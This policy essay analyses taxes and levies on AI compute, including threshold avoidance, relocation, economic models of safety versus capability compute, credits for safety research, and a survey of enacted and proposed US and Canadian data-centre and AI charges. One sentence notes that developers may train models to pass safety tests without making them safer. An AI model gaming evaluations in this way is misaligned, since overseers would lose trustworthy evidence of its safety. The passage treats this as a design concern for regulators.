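A levy that applies only above a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the government charges 50 cents per chip-hour for every training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose run takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and 10 million chip-hours owes $5 million. If the developer trains the model in four stages of 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, and the law treats each stage as a separate run, the developer owes nothing.

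The levy could instead cover all the computation behind a model, including the computation used to train any earlier model it builds on. But a small company that adapts someone else's open model might then owe a levy on training it had no part in. To avoid this, the law could charge the original developer for the original training and each later company only for the computation it adds.

Tax-free allowances create a similar problem. Under the $100 million allowance discussed with entry fees, a developer that splits into two companies gets a second allowance. Treating companies under common ownership as one would stop the simplest version of this, but two independent companies could still share the work, with one training a model and the other refining and selling it.

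A flat levy on every chip-hour is harder to avoid by splitting up runs than a levy that starts at a threshold. Four runs of 2.5 million chip-hours incur the same total charge as one run of 10 million, whether one company or four companies do them. This is a strong argument against thresholds, even if a flat levy means collecting small sums from many harmless users. The government could send fewer bills by collecting the levy from data-centre operators.

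Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on buying data-centre compute would encourage large companies to build their own data centres. A per-unit charge on internal use would remove that incentive. They also suggest using a company's own advertising to decide what counts as AI, so that a company that claims to sell AI would pay the levy on all the compute its data centres use. This would discourage exaggerated claims, but it would miss a developer that trained a powerful model in secret and did not advertise it.

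Developers can avoid a levy on any base except sales by moving abroad. Suppose that training abroad costs a developer an extra 20 cents a chip-hour because of slower networks and less reliable power. The developer will stay if the levy is 15 cents and leave if it is 50 cents. If it leaves, the government collects nothing and its citizens are hardly any safer, because a catastrophe that starts abroad could still reach them. If all developers faced the same cost of moving, 20 cents would be the highest useful rate, even if each chip-hour did 50 cents of harm.

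Irwin and colleagues cite research finding that innovative companies tend to move to countries with lower marginal tax rates. That research wasn't about compute levies, and an AI developer may care more about electricity, staff and access to chips. Training is probably easier to move than deployment, because running a model far from its customers can slow its answers, while training it far away doesn't.

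A country could charge for training when a developer starts selling the model there. If the model took 10 million chip-hours to train and the country had 30 percent of its users, the developer would owe the levy on 3 million. The developer would owe the same amount wherever it was based, but the government would need reliable records from data centres that it couldn't inspect. The government might also face retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services used by their residents, many of which come from American companies. They suggest that groups of countries adopt such taxes together.

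### Whether customers or research should give up compute

If a government can charge for training and deployment separately, it has to decide which should shrink. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan examines a closely related choice, in which a regulator wants one developer to do more safety research and can take the compute from customers or from capability research. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and allows each stage of capability to be delayed by at most 12 months.

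Moving a percentage point of compute to safety reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before stronger models arrive. But taking compute from capability research also delays the end of the takeoff period, when that research stops and its chips become available for other work.

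How much customers lose from the delay depends on whether they can use those chips. If they can, their share of compute rises to 95 percent at the end, and finishing improves their services by 64 percent. They then lose a lot from delay, so they should give up compute during the takeoff period instead. If customers can't use more than their original 45 percent, finishing improves their services by only 13 percent, and some compute should come from research as well. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period.

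That threshold depends on how much compute research already uses. Taking one percentage point from research causes less delay when research has a large share. In Gan's calculations, once research uses more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it loses less than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use later. Anthropic's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers, which points to cutting research. But that figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research alone may be below 64 percent. OpenAI's share for research and development fell from about three quarters in 2024, above 64 percent, to about half in 2025, below it.

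The size of the cut also matters, because the less compute customers have left, the more they lose from giving up another unit. If customers give up more than about 30 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, taking any further safety compute from research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the freed chips later.

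Gan's model has no prices, and the regulator dictates how a developer uses its compute. Under a levy, the developer decides what to do with the compute it saves. The table shows why this difference matters. The second and third rows come from putting different shares into Gan's equations, and the others are Gan's results.

| Change to the original split | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
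|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| Ten points from customers to capability research | 17 months | 77% |
| Ten points from capability research to customers | 19.3 months | 72% |
| About ten points from customers to safety | 18 months | 58% |
| About nine points from capability research to safety | 19.2 months | 55% |

A levy on deployment alone could lead to the second row, because it makes research cheaper relative to serving customers. It would then speed up the race it was meant to slow. A levy on training alone could lead to the third row, which is a small improvement. Moving compute to safety produces much larger gains, whether it is taken from training or deployment.

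Gan's hazard equation gives another reason not to rely on a deployment charge. In the equation, the danger from a model in use does not depend on how many chips serve its customers, so a charge based on the harm from deployment compute would be zero. That is too low in practice, because more use probably brings more misuse, but the equation still supports charging more for capability research than for serving customers.

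### Whether dearer compute makes developers safer

A uniform levy makes safety research more expensive too, so it could leave each developer's models less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this happens. In their model, competing developers buy compute at a common price and divide it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and safety lowers its chance of causing a disaster that would hurt them all. For each developer,

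odds of causing no disaster = constant × (safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θ × β)

The exponents are elasticities. One percent more safety compute improves the odds by α percent. One percent more performance compute raises performance by β percent, and each percent of extra performance worsens the odds by θ percent. If θ is large, powerful models are much harder to make safe.

When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if

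θ × β > α

The odds have to respond more strongly to performance spending than to safety spending. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its formal claim and equations support the version given here.

Suppose a developer has an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster (odds of 4 to 1), α and β are both 0.5, and a levy makes the developer halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, its chance of causing no disaster rises to 83 percent, because lower performance makes the safety problem easier. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 77 percent, because the loss of safety research matters more.

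Nobody knows which case frontier AI resembles. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew. That would favour cheap compute, but avoiding rude or dangerous answers in 2022 is a much easier problem than controlling a model that can do its own research. Jensen and colleagues also confirmed their claims by solving their economic model for many sets of values instead of proving them for every case. In that model, developers can't enter or leave, and there is no timeline, so it leaves out any benefit from powerful AI arriving later.

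A levy with a reduced rate for small companies could make the race more dangerous by keeping it close. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one of which gets more performance from the same compute, and halve the price of compute for one or the other. When θ is moderately high, giving the discount to the stronger developer is safer than giving it to the weaker one, because a bigger lead lets the stronger developer put less into racing. When θ is higher still, neither should get a discount. Making compute almost free for only one developer also leads to safety, because its rival effectively drops out.

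Whether scarcer compute helps can also depend on the number of developers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of a firm's resources on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. If that number were five, for example, taking resources from three developers would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came, while taking them from eight would both delay it and make it safer. The levy's effect on safety could therefore reverse as developers entered, even if the rate matched the harm done by each chip-hour. Their theory doesn't identify the critical number for the real industry, so a government couldn't tell in advance whether three or eight developers would be above or below it.

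### Exempting or crediting safety compute

Jensen and colleagues consider only a price that applies to safety and performance compute alike. Their equations imply that a levy exempting safety compute would reduce the chance of disaster whenever θ is positive, because developers would use less performance compute without paying more for safety compute. In the example where θ is 0.5, halving only performance compute raises the chance of causing no disaster from 80 to 83 percent, while halving both kinds lowers it to 77 percent. The exemption therefore makes a harmful levy useful, unless better performance makes models easier to control.

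A credit goes further and pays developers for safety research. If a unit of safety knowledge is worth $300 million and a billion chip-hours of research produces half a unit, the right credit is 15 cents a chip-hour.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, propose a tax credit of this kind for AI safety research in the United States, with incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times as much in capability as in safety. They argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so it avoids the objection that regulation would help China win the AI race.

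But if a credit leaves capability research just as profitable, developers still have the same reason to race. Gan finds that if every developer had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, five times the usual share, the probability of catastrophe in a race between three developers would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If they also coordinated their pace, the probability would be 4.1 percent. A credit therefore works better alongside a charge on capability research than in place of one.

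Both exemptions and credits reward mislabelling. With a levy of 10 cents and a credit of 15 cents per chip-hour, a developer gains 25 cents for each chip-hour of capability research it labels as safety research. Relabelling 50 million chip-hours gains it $12.5 million. If a developer that is caught must repay the gain plus a penalty four times as large, cheating is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 20 percent.

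Even honest labels are currently unreliable. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and its estimate of how much research compute goes to safety relies on staff's best efforts to label one week of work. A levy would require much better records and would give companies a new reason to distort them.

Some safety research also advances capability, so it belongs under both labels. Gan tested how much this matters by having a regulator choose a fixed split of compute before knowing how safety research works. When safety research didn't advance capability, the regulator's choice raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best informed choice. When it could, the increase was as much as 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether safety research also advanced capability would eliminate that loss, but knowing how productive it was would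 not reduce it. Auditors should therefore check whether safety research advances capability before trying to judge how productive it is.

Faivre and Cen discuss reducing a developer's tax if its models do well on safety tests. This avoids labelling compute, but developers may train their models to pass the tests without making them much safer. The tests would have to change often, and the evaluators who design them are already scarce.

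Capping the exemption would limit the damage from mislabelling. If safety compute is exempt only up to 15 percent of a developer's total, a developer that uses 5 percent for safety can mislabel at most another 10 percent. For a developer using a billion chip-hours, with a levy of 10 cents per chip-hour, that would cost the government $10 million. The credit could apply only to research that the developer publishes or gives to public evaluators. Everyone can use published methods, and few developers would give away valuable capability research to save 25 cents a chip-hour.

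## AI levies enacted and proposed

Legislators who want to charge for AI have mostly based the charge on electricity, hardware costs or company sales, which are already measured. The table lists three enacted charges and five proposed by members of the US Congress. None of the eight sets its rate by the harm that compute does to the safety stock. The Gallego and Moreno rows are based on *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown that lists no use for the revenue from either charge.

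| Measure | Who pays | Unit and rate | Where the money goes | If payers are added | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Data-centre operators | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | State budget, up to $600 million a year | Same rate up to that limit, then a lower one | In force from July 2026 to June 2028 |
| Alberta | Operators at grid-connected sites of 75 megawatts or more | 1 to 2% a year of the discounted cost of hardware | Provincial budget | Same rate | Law; first applies on 31 December 2026 |
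| New York | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or more | A share of the regulator's costs | The state's AI oversight office | Lower average bill | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Wyden | Data-centre operators | Percentage of gross receipts, not yet fixed | Undecided, with help for displaced workers a priority | Same rate | Discussion draft |
| Gallego | Data centres | 10% of gross revenue | – | Same rate | White paper |
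| Moreno | Large AI data centres | 100% of state and local incentives | – | Same rate | Bill |
| Casar | Large AI companies | Percentage of tokens or AI sales, rising with unemployment | Public jobs programme | Same rate | Bill |
| Salinas | Data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Conservation, housing, toxic-waste sites, roads and energy loans | Same rate | Bill |

### Virginia's electricity tax

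Virginia taxes the electricity that data centres use, whether they buy it or generate it themselves. In *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, Wingfield (2026) calls the tax the first of its kind. The example training run uses 10,000 chips and 15 million kilowatt-hours, and would cost its operator $165,000 in tax, or 1.65 cents per chip-hour.

Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state keeps no more than $600 million a year. It refunds the rest, less the cost of collecting it, to operators in proportion to the tax they paid, so the net rate falls if the industry's growth pushes revenue above that limit. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, gives the example of a year in which the state collects $650 million. The refund would be about $50 million, and the net rate would drop from 1.1 cents to 1.02.

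Collections reach the $600 million limit when data centres use 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of about 6,200 megawatts. News From The States reports a load of roughly 5,050 megawatts in 2024, so growth of less than a quarter is enough to reach the limit. Until then, a new data centre doesn't affect what the others pay. After that, the tax becomes a cost-recovery levy that divides a fixed $600 million among the operators. At 12,000 megawatts, the net rate would be 0.57 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator using 30 percent of the power would then pay about 0.4 cents more in tax for an extra kilowatt-hour, because using it would slightly lower the rate on all the operator's power.

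The tax may expire before the load gets that high. But by the end of 2025, large users had asked Dominion, the state's largest electricity company, for 70,000 megawatts, and meeting just a few of those requests would lower the net rate.

TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the tax as a Pigouvian instrument. It refers to regional harms from data centres, such as strain on the electricity supply, rather than anything an AI model might do. Even for those harms, the refund lowers the rate as the demand that causes them grows.

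Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. According to TaxProf Blog, the exemption costs the state about three times as much as the new electricity tax can raise, so compute in Virginia is still cheaper than it would be under ordinary taxes. The industry's lobbyists had asked for roughly this arrangement.

### Alberta's hardware levy and its tax credit

Alberta charges for owning computing hardware. A site reaches the 75-megawatt threshold with about 50,000 chips of the kind in the example run. Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) gives the formula

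levy = (45% × cost of newer equipment + 15% × cost of older equipment) × rate

Equipment counts as newer in the calendar year it comes into use and the following two years. Under the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Amendments to Bill 12* (2025), the rate is 2 percent for the share of a site's electricity that comes from existing grid supply and 1 percent for the rest. A site with no connection to the grid owes nothing.

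Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre opens in 2026 with 67,000 chips, and all its hardware costs C$3 billion. It gets 80 percent of its electricity from existing supply and 20 percent from a power plant built for it, so its rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 1.8 percent. The levy is 1.8 percent of C$1.35 billion, or C$24.3 million a year, until 2028. From 2029 it drops to C$8.1 million.

If the chips run all year, the first levy comes to 4.1 Canadian cents per chip-hour. The operator owes the same total however many hours the chips run, so the levy could discourage an operator from buying chips but not from using the ones it has.

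A tax credit removes most of that effect too. Alberta lets operators subtract the levy from their provincial corporate income tax. If this operator owes C$40 million in income tax, it pays C$24.3 million in levy and C$15.7 million in income tax, the same total it would pay without a levy. Another C$100 million of chips would raise its levy by C$810,000 and lower its income tax by the same amount, so the levy gives it no reason to buy fewer chips.

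The credit is worth less to an operator that has to wait for it. If the operator first owes income tax four years after paying the levy, the delay costs it C$4.3 million, or 18 percent of the levy, at a 5 percent discount rate. If it owes no provincial tax within seven years, the credit expires and the operator bears the whole C$24.3 million levy. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this could happen often, because tax rules let operators write off new hardware so fast that they report losses for years.

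The levy is therefore a real cost mainly for companies that are growing quickly or losing money, while an established, profitable rival gets its payment back. It makes entry more expensive for an unprofitable newcomer, and the formula doesn't tie that extra cost to any danger the newcomer adds. The EU's fee on large platforms instead favors companies without a profit by exempting them.

Some operators may also keep today's rates for up to 25 years. The province can sign agreements of that length, and the payments under an agreement only have to match what the formula would have produced on the day of signing. If a later government doubled the rate, its largest data centres could be exempt from the increase.

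When the government presented the plan, Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, said that data centres "need to pay their fair share of taxes" and that he wanted projects to bring their own power, according to CTV News. The design fits those aims quite well, but it has little to do with AI safety, since an operator could train a model at an off-grid site in Alberta and owe no levy, however dangerous the model.

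### Paying for New York's AI regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes closest to a charge for AI safety. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold almost three times the size of the example run. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year must also pay for the new state office that supervises them. The office will receive reports of serious incidents and summaries of the companies' own assessments of catastrophic risk.

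Each of these developers owes a pro rata share of the office's operating costs, but DWT doesn't specify how the shares are measured. Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and five developers qualify. If they split the cost equally, each pays $4 million, or $2.5 million if three more developers join. This charge would be a yearly entry fee, similar to the American fee per nuclear reactor, and wouldn't increase with a developer's compute use. If the office divided its costs in proportion to compute use, the charge would instead be a cost-recovery levy.

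In both cases the total charge equals the office's budget, whatever the harm. That budget covers costs such as inspectors' salaries, which don't rise with the probability of a catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* itself points towards a different principle in its statement of purpose, which says that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

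Equal shares would also take the largest percentage of revenue from the smallest developers above the threshold. A $4 million bill is 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.008 percent for one that earns $50 billion, while a developer that earns $499 million pays nothing.

The law should still give researchers a useful official count of large frontier developers. Each developer must file a statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone could then see how the number of developers changes and what happens to the amount they are charged. This wouldn't show whether a levy restrains compute, because a few million dollars is far too little to affect a company that spends billions on chips. The law may also end early. DWT considers it a likely target for the Trump administration, which wants to block state rules on AI development.

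### Federal taxes on receipts, power and subsidies

Senator Ron Wyden's proposal is the most detailed federal one. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, August 2026) set it out as a tax on operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". The draft bill that followed leaves the rate open, but Mayer Brown reports that the rate would be higher for data centres used by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services. Senator Ruben Gallego's version has a rate of 10 percent.

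Gallego's tax is 10% of receipts, so the charge per chip-hour rises and falls with the price of compute. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the tax is 30 cents. If new data centres open and the rent falls to $2, the tax falls to 20 cents. If new AI developers bid for the same chips and push the rent up to $4, the tax rises to 40 cents. The charge could therefore move in the right direction when developers enter, but only by coincidence, because it responds to a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of evaluators.

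The proposal from Wyden's staff handles internal use well. A company that trains models in its own data centre has no sales to tax, so the proposal estimates minimum receipts for the data centre from its costs plus a profit margin, and taxes that minimum or actual receipts, whichever is higher. Suppose a data centre costs $2 billion a year in worn-out equipment and $500 million in power, rent and wages, and the margin is 20 percent. Its minimum receipts are $3 billion. If the company records only $1 billion of internal sales, it owes $90 million at a 3 percent tax rate instead of $30 million.

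This rule would apply only to the biggest operators, such as those with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve a very large customer. Frontier developers are the companies most likely to meet those conditions. The rule is probably the most useful part of the federal proposals for a safety levy to borrow, because much of the compute that makes models more capable has no customer.

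For all but the largest companies, the tax would fall by the share of a data centre's assets that came into use before 2024. If a fifth of the assets are that old, the tax would be a fifth lower. A medium-sized newcomer has no old assets, so it would pay more than an established competitor of the same size on the same receipts.

Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would tax data centres' electricity nationwide at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, nearly the same rate as Virginia's. It would divide the money equally among five federal funds, none of them related to AI. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that data centres use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The bill does not cap revenue, so the rate would stay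 the same however many data centres opened.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) asked Wyden's committee to consider an energy tax as well. It suggested adjusting the tax each year for operators that lower household electricity rates by at least 1 percent. This would reward companies for reducing a specific harm, which the other federal proposals mostly don't do.

A bill from Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would put a 100 percent tax on the incentives that large AI data centres get from states and cities, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). In Virginia, where the sales-tax exemption is worth three times the electricity tax, such a bill could cost operators more than the electricity tax does. Setting the tax also requires no estimate of harm. But cancelling a subsidy only returns compute to its ordinary price, which includes no charge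 for the damage compute might do.

The federal government also has one charge that works a little like a levy on chips. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government got a quarter of the proceeds. A tariff he imposed in January 2026 collects that share as the chips pass through the United States. It charges 25 percent on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, and exempts chips used in American data centres. On a $30,000 chip, the tariff comes to $7,500, or about 21 cents an hour over four years of constant use. That is much more than Virginia's 1.65 cents, but an American developer that expands at home doesn't pay it, because it falls on chips bound for Chinese buyers.

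### A token tax that follows unemployment

Representative Greg Casar's bill is the only measure in the table with a rate that rises automatically as a harm, unemployment, gets worse. Large AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. According to PRIA, a website that tracks legislation, all the receipts would go into a trust fund for that purpose.

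The design resembles a compute levy that rises as the number of evaluation teams falls. Its advantage over such a levy is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes unemployment figures every month, and AI companies can't easily influence them. There seems to be no comparable official figure for the safety stock.

Even with good data, the index is crude. If a banking crisis put millions of people out of work, the tax on AI would go up even though AI had caused none of the losses. The rate also depends on total unemployment rather than on marginal harm, meaning how many jobs an additional token eliminates. If AI use doubled while unemployment stayed the same, each token would be doing half as much harm on average, but the rate wouldn't change.

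Casar's choice of base is easier to defend. He argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. In an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog, he adds that taxing the higher of two values stops companies from escaping the tax by changing what counts as a token, one of the tricks that worry Irwin and colleagues. Open models are harder to tax. The bill would tax a company that runs one itself if it does so to reduce its workforce costs, so a tax inspector would have to determine the company's reason.

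### What these measures can test

Virginia has shown that a government can start charging for AI's inputs quickly. Legislators agreed on the tax in late June 2026, it took effect on 1 July, and the first payments fell due in September. Electricity companies add it to the bills they already send. Alberta's law adds together the capacity of data centres under related ownership, so a company can't avoid the threshold by building two 50-megawatt sites.

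The measures also show that local harms move voters. In the November elections, voters favoured limits in 52 of the 53 local data-centre measures that Ballotpedia had counted by mid-month, according to Akin. Mayer Brown cites an exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The proposals' sponsors talk mainly about electricity bills, land, water and jobs. A safety levy could draw on this support, but there would then probably be pressure to set a rate that matched local complaints.

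Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, when Wyden is due to become chairman of the Senate's tax committee. The bills in the table lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Akin thinks Congress is more likely to end existing tax breaks for data centres than to pass Wyden's full tax, since some Republicans support ending the breaks and most bills need Republican votes in the Senate.

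Of the eight measures, only New York's spends its revenue on overseeing frontier AI. Christoph's scheme for tradable training permits would also pay for audits and testing, but it exists only as an essay. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a July 2026 package in which Senator Mark Warner proposed both compulsory government access to frontier models before release and a new tax regime for data centres. The two proposals are separate, and the tax is not intended to fund testing of the models.

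The measures in the table don't show whether a levy set at the value of the safety stock still works after new developers enter. None of them sets its rate this way, and only Virginia's has collected any money. Several more years of data from Virginia wouldn't help much, because it taxes data-centre operators, and three new AI laboratories could rent space from an existing operator without adding a taxpayer.

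Virginia's rate is also too low to show much about how developers respond to a price. The tax adds about half a percent to the price of a chip that rents for $3 an hour. In an industry growing this fast, nobody could detect the effect of such a small increase. A proper test would need a much larger charge on developers themselves, figures for each developer's compute before and after others entered, and measurements of how the safety stock changed.

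### The economists' objection and the replies

Many economists think that taxing AI directly is a mistake. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that the two aims of such a tax, slowing AI down and raising money, work against each other. The less AI companies use, the less there is to tax. They would rather tax income from capital more heavily, because most of the gains from AI are likely to go to capital.

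Gordon and Patel are concerned about the national debt, and the proposals look small beside it. Salinas's tax would cover less than 0.1 percent of the $2 trillion federal deficit. They cite a study in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of yearly national output to at least 126 percent by 2056, even though AI improves the budget in every scenario.

They are right that one rate can't serve both aims, and in the running example the conflict gets worse as more developers enter. For Case B, where outsiders bear all the harm, the table compares the rate that raises the most money with the rate that corrects the harm.

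| Case B | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate that raises the most money | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue at that rate | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Society's net gain at that rate | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| Rate that corrects the harm | 5 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Revenue at that rate | 50 | 89 | 128 |
| Society's net gain at that rate | 50 | 66.7 | 80 |

With two developers, the two rates happen to be the same. With eight, a finance ministry seeking the most revenue would still charge 5, and society would be worse off than if the industry didn't exist. A government that came to depend on the levy would have a reason to resist raising the rate to 8, because the increase would reduce levy revenue by more than a third.

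Taxing profits has the opposite weakness. If the government takes half of every developer's profit, the most profitable amount of compute doesn't change. Four developers in Case B would pay 100 in tax, more than the corrective levy raises, and would keep using 40 units of compute, three times the best total. The economists' argument is a good reason not to fund a government from a compute levy, but it doesn't count against a levy meant to change behaviour.

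Gordon and Patel also object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its cost spreads through the economy when businesses use AI to make other things. A bakery that does its accounts with AI would pay the tax, and so would the mill that sells it flour. Economists generally advise against taxing what businesses buy from each other, because it pushes them towards less efficient ways of working. They make an exception for inputs that harm other people, such as coal. Whether this exception covers compute depends on the size of a × v, the social cost of a unit of compute, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

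Casar replied differently, telling the interviewer quoted on TaxProf Blog that sales of AI would grow as AI took more jobs, whereas a company's profits might have nothing to do with AI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports his bill, describes the tax as a kind of insurance that will raise little money if the industry is wrong about replacing workers but will make money available if it is right. This works better for unemployment than for a catastrophe, because a government can help people after they lose their jobs but would have to spend the money before a catastrophe to prevent it.

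Opinion on token taxes is also divided outside Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes two specialists, Lockwood and Bray. Lockwood is open to the idea and thinks a tax on consumption could raise a lot of revenue if earnings from work collapsed. Bray expects an AI excise to hurt innovation and would rather extend value-added tax, a general tax on sales, to digital services it doesn't yet cover.

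The remaining objection is that companies will move abroad. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours simple and neutral taxes, criticised Wyden's and Warner's plans to stop data centres from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year. The plans don't apply to investment outside the United States, so the group fears they could drive data centres overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, which favours small government, has the same worry about blocking data centres, but he supports abolishing their subsidies because he expects companies to build them anyway. The white paper by Wyden's staff explains how to tax data centres in space but leaves those in other countries for later.

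Industry executives gave similar warnings in Alberta, saying the province's "server tax" could hold back investment (Hemmadi, 2025). More than 16,000 megawatts of data-centre projects were waiting to connect to the grid, according to a commentary published on Mondaq soon after the announcement, and the grid operator's September 2025 update put the figure above 20,000. The province's peak demand is about 12,000 megawatts. The queue didn't empty after the announcement, but joining it commits a company to very little, and nobody had yet paid the levy. The grid operator had also said it could connect only about 1,200 megawatts in the near term, which probably limits construction far more than a tax that profitable companies get back.
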